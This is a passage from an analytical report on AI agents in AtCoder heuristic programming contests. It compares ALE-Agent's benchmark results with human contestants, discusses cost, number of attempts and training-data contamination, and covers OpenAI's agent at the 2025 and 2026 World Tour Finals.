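| AHC024 | 4 hours | 1980 | 1830 |
| AHC026 | 4 hours | 1965 | 1320 |
| AHC039 | 4 hours | 2880 | 2039 |
| AHC046 | 4 hours | 2153 | 737 |
| **Short average** | | **2285** | **1448** |
| AHC008 | 343 hours | 1189 | 1061 |
| AHC011 | 199 hours | 1652 | 1531 |
| AHC016 | 216 hours | 1457 | 1199 |
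| AHC025 | 199 hours | 1331 | 886 |
| AHC027 | 216 hours | 1740 | 719 |
| **Long average** | | **1474** | **1079** |

The full agent's worst result in a short contest is better than its best in a long one. If contest length made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance about once in 250 times.

The agent's lower performance in long contests doesn't prove that it is bad at long work, because it had only four hours on every problem. Performance is based on rank, and in the long contests the agent was ranked against people who had between eight days and two weeks. Even an hour a day over that time adds up to more than four hours, so an agent equally good at both kinds of problem would still score lower on the long ones. The agent's average performance in long contests was 1474, above the human average of 1257.

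ALE-Bench's rules allowed the agent to run for the full length of each contest, but Imajuku and colleagues limited it to four hours, possibly in part because of cost. The full agent spent about $25 an hour on model calls. At that rate, a long contest would have cost between $5,000 and $8,600.

It isn't clear how much the extra time would have helped. When o4-mini-high spent four hours revising a single program on AHC041, a short contest, its score kept rising significantly until well into that period. On AHC045, which lasted ten days, its score hardly improved in four hours. An agent that gets stuck that early would gain little from another nine days.

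The tree search also helped less on long problems. Together with its larger budget, it added 837 points to the short average and 395 to the long one. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that an AI can rank higher in a short contest by trying many approaches, since a person has time for only a few. In a long contest, people develop more sophisticated solutions, which are harder to match this way.

The effects of time and ability could be separated either by letting the agent run for ten days or by comparing its programs with what people had written after their first four hours. ALE-Bench lacks the live leaderboard data needed for the second method.

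Sakana AI sees the AHC058 win as part of a trend measured by METR, a research organization that estimates the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR usually reports a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Estimating this requires many tasks with a clear pass mark. AHC058 was a single task with no pass mark, so the win does not establish a time horizon of four hours.

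### Comparison with people of a similar rating

ALE-Agent's ten benchmark results convert to a rating of 2222, so the closest human comparison is people rated 2200 to 2300. The last row shows people rated close to the agent's later 2592.

| | Average performance | 1600 or better | 2000 or better | 2400 or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Agent, ten problems | 1879 | 70% | 30% | 20% |
| People rated 2200 to 2300 | 1786 | 66.9% | 36.5% | 9.1% |
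| People rated 2500 to 2600 | 2066 | 82.7% | 59.7% | 27.0% |

The agent's results are much like those of a person with its rating, except that it reached 2400 on two of ten problems, about twice the expected share of 9.1%. The difference could easily be luck, because someone with a 9.1% chance of reaching 2400 in any one contest would do it at least twice in ten contests about 23% of the time.

The average is also uncertain because the agent's results varied so much, from 1189 to 2880. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is roughly 1510 to 2250. An average of 1510 is typical of people rated about 1850, while 2250 is well above the average for people rated 2500 to 2600.

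That calculation treats the ten problems as a random sample, but they were chosen to be hard, and models do worse on them than on the full set. With sequential refinement, o4-mini-high averaged 1520 on all 40 problems but 1411 on these ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model inside ALE-Agent, averaged 1352 on all 40 and 1198 on the ten. The agent might therefore compare better with people on all 40 problems.

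Each configuration also ran only once. Imajuku and colleagues argue that luck matters less than it might seem, because every result comes from hours of trial and revision in which good and bad steps even out. This is plausible for the search, but a program can still fail in the final test. In the sequential-refinement runs, timeouts left Gemini 2.5 Pro with performances of 123 on AHC012 and −70 on AHC020. A similar failure on AHC039 would have cut ALE-Agent's average by almost 300 points.

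### How much the number of attempts matters

ALE-Agent produced about 1,000 programs per benchmark problem, compared with a person's dozen, so it had far more chances to find a good one. A high rank shows that the agent can produce an excellent program in the time allowed, but not that it reasons as well as a top contestant on each attempt. Nochide concluded from the logs that people still thought more accurately. If only one attempt in 500 contains a very good idea, the agent can still match a person who has the idea straight away, provided that something reliably picks out that attempt.

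In these contests, the scorer evaluates each solution within seconds. Many practical problems have no such scorer. An airline that wants better crew schedules may need weeks to agree on what a good schedule is, and it can't test a thousand schedules on its staff. ALE-Agent's method should transfer best to problems that already have a fast and accurate simulator.

Still, the number of attempts can't be the whole explanation. The best of 25,600 programs from gpt-oss-120b scored far below the leaders on AHC058, and models sometimes find an important idea in far fewer tries. In AHC035, contestants had to breed seeds with high values on several criteria. A key insight was to preserve the highest available value for each criterion through the breeding. DeepSeek-R1 based its program on this idea and reached a performance of 2348, although it averaged only about 48 responses per problem. Its program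 used a simple greedy method, while the best human contestants refined the same approach with techniques such as annealing.

Sakana AI sees the agent's dependence on so many calls as a problem to fix. It wants to combine trial and error with more efficient, human-like thinking and to make the agent better at managing its own work.

### Expert advice, training data and copying

People who knew the contests well gave ALE-Agent its guidance prompts. This gave it little unfair advantage, since human contestants learn the same standard techniques from tutorials and each other. The prompts also made little measurable difference in the benchmark.

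The human contribution matters more for another of Sakana AI's claims, that the win proves AI can make original scientific discoveries. People had already defined the goal, built the scorer, designed the search and suggested which techniques to consider. Finding one unexpected solution within that framework is an achievement, but it is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

The benchmark results may be affected by contest material in the models' training data. Imajuku and colleagues plotted each model's performance against the contest dates and saw no notable change at the model's cutoff date. This test could easily miss a small effect, because few of the 40 contests came after the newest models' cutoffs and results vary widely between problems. The review for copied code covered 12 programs, none by ALE-Agent. Three of the agent's programs reached a performance of 2000 or more, on AHC015,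 AHC039 and AHC046, and would have been worth checking too.

AHC046 took place after the Gemini version that ALE-Agent used was released on 25 March 2025, so it partly tests whether the agent's results depend on having seen the problems in training. The agent reached 2153 on it, a little below its average of 2318 on the other four short problems. One problem can't rule out that prior exposure raised the other results by that much, but the agent can clearly do well on a problem it hasn't seen before.

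The live contests are much better evidence on this point, because the agent could not have learned the solutions to AHC047 or AHC058 in training.

Later work on the same problems doesn't have this advantage. ShinkaEvolve improved on ALE-Agent's AHC039 result, and TTT-Discover beat ALE-Agent's AHC058 score by about 0.005%. But both runs took place after the contests, when the winning scores and many solutions were public and the developers had no time limit. The runs show that other systems can reach the same level, but they don't show that those systems would have won during the contests.

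### OpenAI's agent in the World Tour Finals

The strongest later evidence comes from the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a yearly championship in Tokyo for about a dozen of the world's best contestants. OpenAI, which sponsored the event, entered an agent in the heuristic division in 2025 and 2026.

The 2025 contest lasted ten hours and took place on 16 July, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), although Sakana AI's announcement dates it to August. OpenAI's model worked without human help and under the same rules as the finalists, as The Decoder reports in *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the scores as about 1.81 trillion points for Psyho and 1.65 trillion for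 the model, a lead of 9.5%.

That was five months before ALE-Agent's win, and it is arguably the more impressive result. AHC058 had many more participants, but the final had a much stronger field and lasted more than twice as long.

OpenAI's agent won the heuristic final in July 2026. The contest now lasted two days, and AtCoder closed submissions from 22:00 to 08:00. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organizers had chosen a problem designed to help people succeed, but the agent still won easily. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

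This result is far better evidence than AHC058 that AI can beat top experts at algorithm engineering. It also weakens the idea that people will beat AI whenever a contest lasts longer than a few hours. The long problems in ALE-Bench's lite version lasted four to seven times as long as this final, so the result doesn't show what would happen over two weeks.

The success of OpenAI's system in the algorithm division the next day gives some evidence of how much it depends on trial and error. Problems there have exact solutions and a program is either right or wrong, so an agent can't improve through small gains in score. The system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that one of the hardest took it about three hours and several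 failed attempts.

During that contest Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small amount of scaffolding that let it use more computing power. It had no internet access. He added that six months earlier, weeks after ALE-Agent's win, OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems. If OpenAI used a similar system in the heuristic division, better models now do much of what ALE-Agent's elaborate scaffolding did in 2025.
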